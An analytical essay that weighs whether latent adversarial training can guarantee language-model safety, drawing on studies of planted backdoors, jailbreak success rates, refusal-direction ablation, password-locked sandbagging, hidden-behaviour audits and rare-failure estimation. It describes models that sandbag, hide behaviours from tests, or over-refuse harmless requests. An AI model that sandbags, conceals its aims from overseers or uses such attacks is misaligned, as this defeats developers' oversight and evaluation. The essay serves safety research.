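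Llama 3 8B became safer, although this training included no harmful requests. On sets of harmful requests, the average share it failed to refuse fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0%, and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. To check that the statements mattered, Le and colleagues trained another version to give the opposite responses. One automated attack succeeded 38% of the time on that version, compared with 26% on the original model and 6% on the model with the good traits.

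The effect was much weaker on Llama 2 7B, where GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34% and PAIR's from 15% to 11%. Both models had already been trained to refuse harmful requests through ordinary safety training. The personality training may have made those refusals more reliable without teaching the models to recognise new harms.

Part of the improvement could also come from general caution. The personality-trained model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests written to look dangerous, and a conventional LAT model refused 99.6%. Neither could have been distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones very well in these borderline cases. The personality-trained Llama 3 still answered 99% of more ordinary harmless requests, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But refusing whatever sounds dangerous would not protect against the kind of harm in the database example, where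 every action looked routine.

### A more concentrated refusal

If LAT made a model's good behaviour depend on many separate mechanisms, an unfamiliar attack would be less likely to disable them all. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected something like this in Llama 2 7B but found the opposite. They compared the model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation in the differences lay along a few directions.

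The two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% in a model trained on edited embeddings. The LAT model's refusals therefore seem to depend on a more compact signal, which is an easier target for anyone who can change the activations.

Abbas and colleagues tested this by removing each model's own refusal direction from its activations while it processed 520 harmful requests. The original model then failed to refuse 80% of the requests, the LAT model 83% and the embedding-trained model 62%. The confidence intervals for the original and LAT models overlap, so the difference between them could be chance. The embedding-trained model's advantage is much clearer. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective one to remove from the other two models.

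Casper and colleagues did not design LAT to resist people who can edit activations, and there may be no text prompt with the same effect as this attack. But the attack still shows a failure in activation space, where LAT's adversary searches. During training, the adversary made limited edits to one early layer, while the attack changed every layer. Training against one set of activation edits therefore gave no clear protection against another.

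### From planted backdoors to misalignment that arises in training

Backdoors are useful to researchers because whoever plants one knows the trigger and can use it to check whether a defence worked. If adversarial training can leave a simple planted backdoor in place, or strengthen it, developers have little reason to rely on such training against a hidden aim that nobody understands.

Successes are harder to generalise from. Ziegler and colleagues note that a deceptive model could wait for clear signs that people are really using it, or misbehave at random at a low rate, as in Hubinger's calculation. A backdoor is a simplified version of the first strategy. The second has no trigger, so we can learn little about it from success against backdoors.

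The way researchers plant a backdoor may also make it easier for LAT to remove. A model that responds to a keyword has to detect the keyword and pass the result to the rest of the network. Jermyn hoped a latent adversary could flip this kind of internal switch, and planting the backdoor more or less ensures that one exists. A model that developed a harmful goal by itself might not have such a switch, and developers might lack examples of its harmful behaviour for the adversary to target.

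There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Someone who plants a backdoor can train the model until it misbehaves only when the trigger is present. An aim that arose as a side effect of training might show up in ordinary behaviour, where developers could notice it. None of these studies compared planted misbehaviour with misbehaviour that arose by itself, so we don't know which is harder to remove.

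When nobody planted the failure, developers also lack a known trigger for the final check. On the model with the SpyL4bb backdoor, DPO alone scored −1.27 with the trigger present, while DPO with LAT scored 2.78. Without the trigger, they scored 4.13 and 3.92. A developer testing only on ordinary prompts would therefore have slightly preferred DPO alone, which left the backdoor working.

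## Whether latent adversarial training is the best available option

Developers have to train their models somehow, even if no method comes with a guarantee. Supporters of LAT can therefore concede that it proves nothing and still argue that it is the best option available. They could mean that LAT lowers the risk of a catastrophe more than any other method would for the same effort and loss of usefulness, or that it gives developers the best grounds for confidence that a model is safe. A method can do one without the other. Developers would learn a great deal from a perfect inspection tool without changing the model, while some kinds of training might make a model much safer without giving anyone a way to know it.

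In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper, the lead author of the first of the two 2024 papers on LAT, describes a gap between the failures that developers find before release and the ones they do not foresee. Casper wants both to shrink this gap, which would lower the risk, and to estimate its size, which would show how much confidence is justified.

### The case for latent adversaries

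Casper wants to test AI models with attacks stronger than any a user could make through text, much as engineers often design a building to hold several times the heaviest load they expect. The attacker may edit the model's activations or briefly retrain its weights. A model that withstands these attacks should be more likely to withstand unfamiliar prompts.

The main attraction of latent adversarial training is that it doesn't require finding the input that triggers a failure. Searches over inputs keep missing some that do. Casper's example is Cygnet, a model that Gray Swan AI had made unusually resistant to attack. Within about a day of its release, people found simple prompts that made it explain how to build a Molotov cocktail.

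LAT also combines easily with other safety training, and Casper reports that it beat R2D2, which trains on text attacks, with 35 to 750 times less compute. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also argues that LAT can produce more lasting changes than training on inputs because activations represent concepts more abstractly. The other routes to a guarantee either need a specification that nobody has written or do not scale to large models.

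The comparison with buildings is only partly apt. Load varies along a single scale, so a building that holds five times the expected load will also hold the expected load. But activations can change in thousands of directions, and a model that withstands very large edits in the directions the adversary tried may still fail on a prompt that moves its activations in a different direction.

Developers can do without the trigger, but the targeted version of LAT still needs examples of the harm, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain.

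Evidence that LAT improves other methods is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it made a model forget hazardous knowledge more thoroughly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight ways of removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. Adding LAT to one of them made it slightly worse, leaving the model able to answer 32% of the test questions correctly, compared with 26% without LAT. The most effective attack on the LAT model's activations or weights also largely reversed the removal, raising its score to 64%, compared with 70% for the original model.

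### Jermyn's condition on timing

Jermyn thought that LAT might prevent deception but could not remove it once it was established. If the Surgeon flipped a deceptive model's internal switch early in training, the model would misbehave in front of its developers, who could train the misbehaviour away. Later in training, the model's internals might be too obscure for any simple edit to expose the deception.

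The 2024 experiments do not test this advice. Both teams applied LAT to models that had already finished most of their training, so their results cannot show whether applying it earlier would stop deception from developing.

Starting LAT early raises practical problems. A language model spends most of its training learning to predict text, including harmful text, and at that stage it may not yet have learned the refusals that the adversary is meant to overturn. Developers also cannot tell when deception begins, so they would have to run LAT throughout training or guess when to start.

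The pressure could also backfire. A commenter on Jermyn's post asked why LAT would not push the network to encrypt its internal workings, since this would also protect it against the Surgeon. Another replied that a model could do this deliberately only if it knew its own activations and could control them. This reply addresses only deliberate encryption, and gradient descent might favour internals that are harder to edit even if the model doesn't intend it.

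### Rival methods

The table compares LAT with its main rivals on both readings of "best".

| Method | As a way to lower risk | As a source of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | Can fix failures whose triggers nobody knows | Shows that one search of the activations found nothing |
| Adversarial training on real inputs | Fixes failures that users could trigger, mostly near the attacks used | Shows that one search of real inputs found nothing |
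| Formal verification | Does not change the model, though training for it may cost accuracy | Gives a proof, so far only for small regions and precise properties |
| Transparency tools | Can show developers what to fix | Could explain why a model behaves well, if the tools were reliable |
| Automated alignment researchers | Fix failures that benchmarks can measure | Give results on tests that the researchers did not optimise for |

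Casper and colleagues found that LAT usually gave better results than adversarial training on inputs or embeddings, but was less predictable and harder to configure. Developers can also combine generated prompts with edits, as Hu and colleagues did. An input adversary also gives people a prompt they can read for every failure, which helps them judge whether the failure could happen in real use.

Casper and colleagues hope that LAT could support stronger assurances, but that depends on the coverage and search premises, and current adversaries satisfy neither.

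Some researchers hope to justify confidence through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that developers could keep the error rate below a limit by continuing to train the system while people use it. That might be enough where a few mistakes are tolerable, but otherwise the argument would need a strong guarantee that training had explored the situations in which the system behaves badly. LAT might help provide that guarantee, but its adversary finds bad internal states, not the situations that would produce them.

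Christiano's case for transparency includes a story about aliens who use human evolution to breed mathematicians. The humans solve every problem the aliens test them on. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. A latent adversary might remove this fear by accident and expose the problem, but the aliens would not know what it had removed. Reliable transparency tools would therefore be a better source of confidence than LAT. Less reliable tools may still lower risk. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a method developed for interpreting activations to defend against jailbreaks, and compares it with LAT.

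FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, questions whether safety plans should depend on robust models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacking program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it won 97% of their games. FAR.AI's researchers estimate a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI arrives, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. They prefer fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the models are easy to exploit.

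They worry most about models that help train or check another model, because the model being trained or checked may learn to exploit them. If that worry is right, developers might gain more by applying LAT to a monitor than to the assistant it watches. This would lower risk, but it wouldn't justify a worst-case claim about either model.

### What automated researchers chose

AI systems can now search for safety training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents read the research literature, proposed methods, trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and shared their results. Each method had about 30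 minutes of training on one processor.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers attempted, although the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

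Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the 1,601 proposed methods by technique, and LAT does not appear among their categories. About 56% of the methods fine-tuned the model on good examples and 28% trained it to prefer one answer to another. Many methods (41%) added adversarial inputs, such as jailbreak text or false premises, to the training prompts.

The agents edited activations mostly for the opposite purpose to LAT's. About a quarter of the methods used steering. On sycophancy, the winning method steered a copy of the model away from flattery and then trained the model to imitate the copy. LAT would have steered the model towards flattery and trained it to resist.

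This is weak evidence against LAT. The agents tended to choose the technique that dominated the literature on each failure, and the 30-minute limit discouraged slow or delicate methods. A broad category could also include a few uses of LAT. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not compare the winning methods with LAT, so their results don't establish which works better. The results do show that developers can reduce many known failures without latent adversaries.

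Simpler methods may also suit the amount of data better. Le and colleagues write that LAT needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Typical training sets in the automated experiments had about 300 to 2,800 examples, depending on the failure. But LAT does not always need so much data, since Le and colleagues themselves ran a version on 66 statements.

Refusals of harmless requests may be a more serious problem for LAT. In a separate experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, the automated researchers tried to reduce ten failures at once, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, and the highest-scoring version failed it. A LAT model that became as cautious as some published ones would probably fail it too.

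Automated researchers need a benchmark to improve, which limits the confidence they can provide. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that new or very rare failures may have no benchmark. LAT's supporters most want to prevent these failures, and LAT has an advantage with them as long as the hidden failure resembles the harmful examples given to the adversary. Automated researchers could also use LAT, so developers do not have to choose between the two.

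### Evidence of use by AI developers

There is little public evidence that AI companies use latent or embedding-space adversaries on the models they sell. The best-known LAT models are research versions of Llama that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

Anthropic's work on automated researchers comes closest to production training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, so it could not have tried LAT. In describing the experiment, Anthropic does not mention using latent adversaries in its production training.

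Companies have used activation edits more in testing. Anthropic, for example, used them to suppress Claude's awareness of being tested. But according to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported attempts to attack Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include changes to activations or weights, although anyone who downloaded the models could make such changes.

AI companies publish few details of their training, so some may use latent adversarial training without saying so. But it is not known to be widely used, so its adoption can't be cited as evidence that developers consider it the best option.

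### Failures that training hides

Christiano warned that developers who use transparency tools to find failures and repeatedly train them away may end up with only the failures they cannot understand. If such a tool revealed a potential catastrophe, he thought developers with any doubts about their methods should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

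Training models until a search finds no failures can leave a larger share of dangerous models than discarding the ones that fail. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden catastrophic failure, and a search exposes 90 of the 100. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are dangerous, or 1.1%. If they instead train the 90 until the search finds nothing, the training might remove the failure in 60 and only make it harder to find in the other 30. All 1,000 models would then pass, and 40 of them would be dangerous, or 4%.

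Training lowered the number of dangerous models from 100 to 40, so it was much better than doing nothing. But a pass is now weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a model that passes is almost four times as likely to be dangerous as it would be if the developers had discarded the failures.

LAT can remove some failures that nobody understands, because its adversary follows gradients and does not depend on human understanding. Transparency-based training may leave those failures in place. However, LAT only changes which failures survive, since it may leave those that a gradient search cannot find.

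Hubinger answered a similar worry about training on a test for acceptable behaviour differently, arguing that the test has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model is not trying to fool anyone, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which the model learns to pass the test without learning the behaviour it was meant to measure. Hubinger thought this problem was solvable. This reply depends on the same condition as Jermyn's plan, so it gives little reassurance to developers who apply LAT to a finished model.

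Success could also make developers too confident. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would find about 24 failures. A million copies of the model working for a year would run into about 20 more, if ordinary use uncovered failures at the same rate per copy. A latent adversary may find failures faster, but developers do not know how many it cannot find.

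Automation could add to the false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research may look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned a model. This risk is not specific to LAT, and its supporters can fairly say that careful reporting and other safeguards would reduce it.

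Another objection is that a latent attack that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety after LAT than before it, because the training may only have made failures harder to find. So far, LAT has not made models immune to such tests. Abbas and colleagues still broke refusals in a LAT model by removing a direction from its activations, and Che and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge from another. Developers could keep a copy of the model from before LAT and test that, though the results would apply only to the earlier version.

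### Holding some adversaries out of training

All these objections are weaker if developers keep some adversaries for testing and never train against them. In the example above, 40 dangerous models passed the original search. Suppose a held-out adversary finds half of them. Then 980 models pass both tests, and 20 of those, or 2%, are dangerous. If the new adversary misses nearly all the same models as the old one and finds only four of the 40, the figure is 3.6%, so the second test adds little.

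The automated experiments show why success against the training adversary is not enough. In one version, agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection using only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks got similar results, with almost no average improvement on benchmarks they had not used. Methods that had to improve on several benchmarks at once did transfer to a held-out one, for all ten failures.

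A held-out test also loses its independence when developers use it to make choices. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their held-out benchmark to pick which of the leading methods to study further, so they treated it as part of the selection and used Petri for the final test. Petri has one AI system improvise conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour from another. On Petri, methods in the middle of the agents' ranking did about as well as those at the top, though the comparison covered only four methods for each of two failures. Further gains on the score that developers optimise may therefore be weak evidence of better behaviour elsewhere.

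For models trained with LAT, the most useful held-out adversary may be one that changes the weights. Che and colleagues attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in 11 ways. Latent attacks tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks. But attacks that retrained the weights on relevant material generally did better than the best text attack, so they gave a more conservative estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt might achieve. This suggests that latent attacks are not the best source of confidence, even among attacks on a model's internals.

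Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so testers may be able to predict the results of many attacks from a few. But attacks that succeed and fail together may also share blind spots. All 65 models were versions of one small model, and the attacks looked for only one kind of knowledge, so these results don't show that the attacks would find a hidden aim.

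Developers also have to decide what to do when a held-out adversary finds a failure. If they train against that adversary, they may fix the failure, but they will need a new adversary to check. If they follow Christiano's advice and rework the project, they can still use the same adversary as a test, but they lose time and money. A company racing to release a model has a strong incentive to train against the adversary and report that the model now passes.

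## What evidence could settle the question

One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model never fails. A search that finds no failures cannot establish that claim, but it may support a narrower one.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| No failure on any input | One confirmed failure | A proof that covers every input |
| A bound on the probability of failure | More failures than the bound makes plausible, on inputs from the stated source | Enough independent trials from that source, or an estimate with a known error |
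| A certificate for a stated set | One failure inside the set | A proof that others have checked |
| No failure found by a stated search | Records showing that the search found one or did not run as described | Complete records of the search |

A single failure can be strong evidence against a claimed bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were below one in a million, 10,000 trials would have at most a 1% chance of producing a failure. The absence of failures is less informative. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so supporting a claim of less than one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

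### Blind tests with planted failures

In the completed backdoor experiments, the researchers who applied LAT knew roughly what harm to look for. A blind test would remove that advantage. One team would plant failures in some models and leave others clean. A second team would apply LAT without knowing which models had failures or what kinds. A third team, with a list of the triggers, would then test which failures remained.

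LAT would pass if it removed nearly all the failures, including those unlike the harmful examples used in training, and left the clean models useful. It would fail if it removed only failures similar to those examples, or if random edits of the same size worked just as well.

The closest published tests are about detecting failures rather than removing them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they hid their abilities in tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. Anthropic's 2025 auditing study of hidden objectives, which inspired the game, had no such decoys.

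A blue team spent 160 person-hours on five models without training them or using gradients, and classified one correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This is encouraging for LAT, which also tries to remove failures without identifying them first. However, training on tests where the models were not sandbagging did not help, so the team still needed a correct answer from the relevant test. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to fix than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

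*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger set of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each behaviour was instilled in four ways. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%.

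Tools that read or edited activations did worse than the best text-based tools, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. None of the tools used gradients to search activations, so these results do not show how well a latent adversary would do.

The same study shows that a model can pass a search it was trained against and still misbehave. At first, the models' outputs often revealed their hidden behaviour, so the team ran automated attacks to elicit such confessions and trained the models not to produce them. The models then produced confessions much less often but kept the behaviour, which the team had deliberately continued to train.

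Even a perfect score in a blind test would support only a modest claim. If LAT removed all 14 kinds of behaviour, and these were a random sample of the kinds that might arise, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of kinds that LAT misses would still be 19%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing about 300 kinds, with LAT removing every one. The sample would not be random either, because people can plant only failures they have thought of.

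### Whether more searching finds more failures

Developers can also plot the number of failures they find against the effort they put into searching. If latent adversarial training (LAT) works well, the curve for a model trained with it should level off early, and a different kind of search should then find almost nothing new.

For models without LAT, the curve can keep rising over thousands of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

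Some of this rise could come from false alarms by the grader, a version of StrongREJECT. But if the grader makes mistakes equally often on every model, false alarms account for at most 17.9% of requests, the figure for Olmo. Most of the rise for Llama is therefore probably real. A fairly easy test would be to repeat the experiment on a model before and after LAT and have people check the flagged answers.

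A flat curve is harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues describe how researchers working on image classifiers checked that attacks did consistently better with more computation. But automated attacks on language models are weak, so a curve may be flat because the search has stalled, not because no failures remain.

A different kind of search can help tell these apart. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a small, random share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up faster than one that doesn't.

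One experiment used five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and the other always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the two, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs. Training too many parameters taught both models to misbehave, while the models learned nothing if too few were trained.

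The method also worked on a failure that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B showed no sign of falsely claiming to have run code in ordinary tests, but a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made it do so. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the full-training score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

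Researchers could test whether latent adversarial training (LAT) removes a behaviour or only hides it by planting a behaviour in a model, applying LAT, and checking whether the model relearns the behaviour faster than a clean model that had the same LAT. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour but not its trigger. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

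Two searches can give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose a latent search finds 40 failures, a prompt search finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The latent search found 24 of the prompt search's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all failures, there are 50 in total. The two searches found 46 between them, so they missed four. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is too low if the failures that are hard for one search to find are also hard for the other, as they probably would be with a hidden trigger. Researchers would also have to decide when a latent edit and a prompt expose the same failure.

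Failures can also turn up without a planned search. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When failures are too rare to find, developers might still be able to estimate their probability. If a reliable estimate fell sharply after LAT, it would support a bound on the probability of failure. If attacks stopped working but the estimate stayed the same, LAT would only have made the failures harder to find.

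Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random text. They used small transformers and eight kinds of random text. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples, and they selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

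The most accurate methods used importance sampling. This draws inputs from a source $q$ that produces the rare output more often than the real source $p$, then corrects for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=t\}\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's top choice, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when that choice is the target token $t$ and zero otherwise. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ is given a weight of 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton used gradients to construct $q$, but like adversarial training, their method still has to find inputs that cause the output.

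The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need such an input. One version splits the model's final activations on each sample into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines parts from different samples, so 65,000 samples give about four billion combinations. Some of these may produce the target token even if no sample did.

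Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in these experiments. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because training a model to lower that method's estimate might remove failures that nobody can trigger, an advantage they say LAT shares. Doing the same with importance sampling would amount to ordinary adversarial training.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The method starts with typical activations, keeps the ones closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If nine stages each keep a tenth, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. A gradient helps keep the copies close to activations that the model normally produces. The method therefore estimates how likely an altered state is, which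 LAT's size limit does not.

On the same models, searches over inputs often found nothing for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. The older activation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. For a worst-case claim, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, so developers might prefer the older method even though it is less accurate.

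Developers usually care about whole answers rather than single tokens. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a given request. They steer the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered one. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the steered one. Its weight is $0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005$. It will appear about 100 times in 500 samples, which gives an estimate of $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$.

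Sampling from the steered model and reweighting the results needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The reweighting converts the result into a probability for the unedited model, so it does not matter if no prompt can produce the steered states. But the estimate applies to only one request, and even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

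Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. They measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it draws the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, they find that it roughly follows:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

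The constants $C$ and $k$ are fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. If $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ at 100 requests and $10^{-4}$ at 1,000, the exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that it will shrink by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold, so $Q$ would be about $10^{-2.7}$ at 10,000 requests and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, at 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low. They assumed requests in deployment would come from the same source as test requests.

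### Why a single trigger defeats extrapolation

This kind of forecast works if the worst requests in deployment continue a pattern that is already visible in testing. A failure with one specific trigger doesn't follow such a pattern. Two models might behave identically, except that one of them does something terrible when it reads a code word that appears in one input in a billion. A test with 1,000 inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of including the code word. If the test doesn't include it, both models produce the same data and get the same forecast, so a low forecast would be wrong about the dangerous model.

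Extrapolating from activations helps only if the trigger mechanism is at least slightly active before the code word appears. If one activation is exactly zero until then, it is zero in every sample, and a distribution fitted to the samples will treat it as fixed. LAT has an advantage here because its adversary can set the activation to a value that no sample produced. But Casper and colleagues' version clips edits to the range of values in the current batch, which would keep this activation at zero.

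Reasoning about the network's calculations might work better. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Parulekar and Liu describe later work that estimates probabilities without sampling, though so far only for simple networks with random weights.

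Even a perfect estimate applies only to its stated source of inputs. If the RSA-2048 model receives random digits, the probability that they contain both factors is below $10^{-600}$, so a correct estimate would be practically zero. That estimate would not cover the danger that somebody publishes the factors. Wu and Hilton suggest using a source broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. But developers would already have to know the factors to generate inputs that contain them with a realistic probability.

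### A certificate at a useful scale

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every state in its set, including those no sample has reached. But existing certificates for a language model's activations cover very small regions or only parts of the network.

The most useful new result would be a proof that a whole model, after latent adversarial training (LAT), cannot produce a particular failure from any activation in a defined set. The set would include the activations that many different prompts produce, and the failure would be one that a program can recognise, such as sending an email to an unapproved address. Every step of the proof would need a proven limit instead of one estimated from samples, and the model would have to remain useful. The proof would establish a worst-case claim for that set, which supporters could then try to enlarge.

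Researchers could run a smaller version of this test now by training two copies of a network small enough for exact verification, one with LAT and one without, and computing the true worst case for each. Carlini and Katz's team did something similar with image classifiers and found that adversarial training had really removed nearby failures. If LAT lowered the true worst case about as much as it lowered the success of attacks, its search would be finding most of the failures that matter, at least in small networks. If the true worst case hardly changed, LAT would mostly be making failures harder for attacks to find.

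If researchers fail to produce larger certificates, that would not refute LAT, because a model can be safe but too hard to verify. It would still be a bad sign for worst-case claims. Rando and colleagues point out that making models robust to even small changes to images remains unsolved after a decade of research. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on such clearly defined problems, there is little hope for the vaguer ones that language models raise.

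### An ordinary input that defeats every latent search

The clearest evidence against a worst-case guarantee would be a model that withstands every available latent attack, including attacks held out of training, but fails on an ordinary prompt. This would refute the inference from "no latent attack works" to "no input causes a failure". Anyone with the model could confirm the failure by running the prompt.

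Existing results come close to settling the question. LAT-trained versions of Llama 3 8B have failed on prompts from a diffusion model, but they have also failed under steering, so developers could have found the weakness with a stronger latent search. Kane and colleagues built models that resisted ten attacks and then misbehaved after a plain instruction, but all ten attacks used text.

Researchers could try to build a counterexample, for instance by giving a model an encrypted plan. If every latent attack missed the plan, the search premise would be false for sabotaged models. Supporters of latent adversarial training (LAT) would find it much harder to dismiss a counterexample that arose without anyone building it.

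Repeated failure to build a counterexample would be some evidence for LAT, though its strength would depend on how hard people had tried. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can miss a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops before reaching the maximum. An optimiser can also find failures too rare to occur in use. A counterexample would refute only the universal claim, and LAT might still make most models safer.

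### What current risk assessments rest on

AI companies lack most of this evidence when they have to decide whether to use and release their models. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It based this judgement on four arguments about its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. None of these arguments alone supports a judgement stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them makes sense if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, but a model good at hiding its aims might undermine several of them.

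The company separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind a trigger would cause. It argues that the expected harm from this kind is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

In their October 2026 review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

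Developers can support a bounded safety claim without searching for hidden failures by arguing that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, whatever its aims. But this argument applies only to current models. Anthropic says it could fail if models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, or if capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Developers who want to rely on LAT once the argument no longer holds would need results from blind tests and held-out searches before then.
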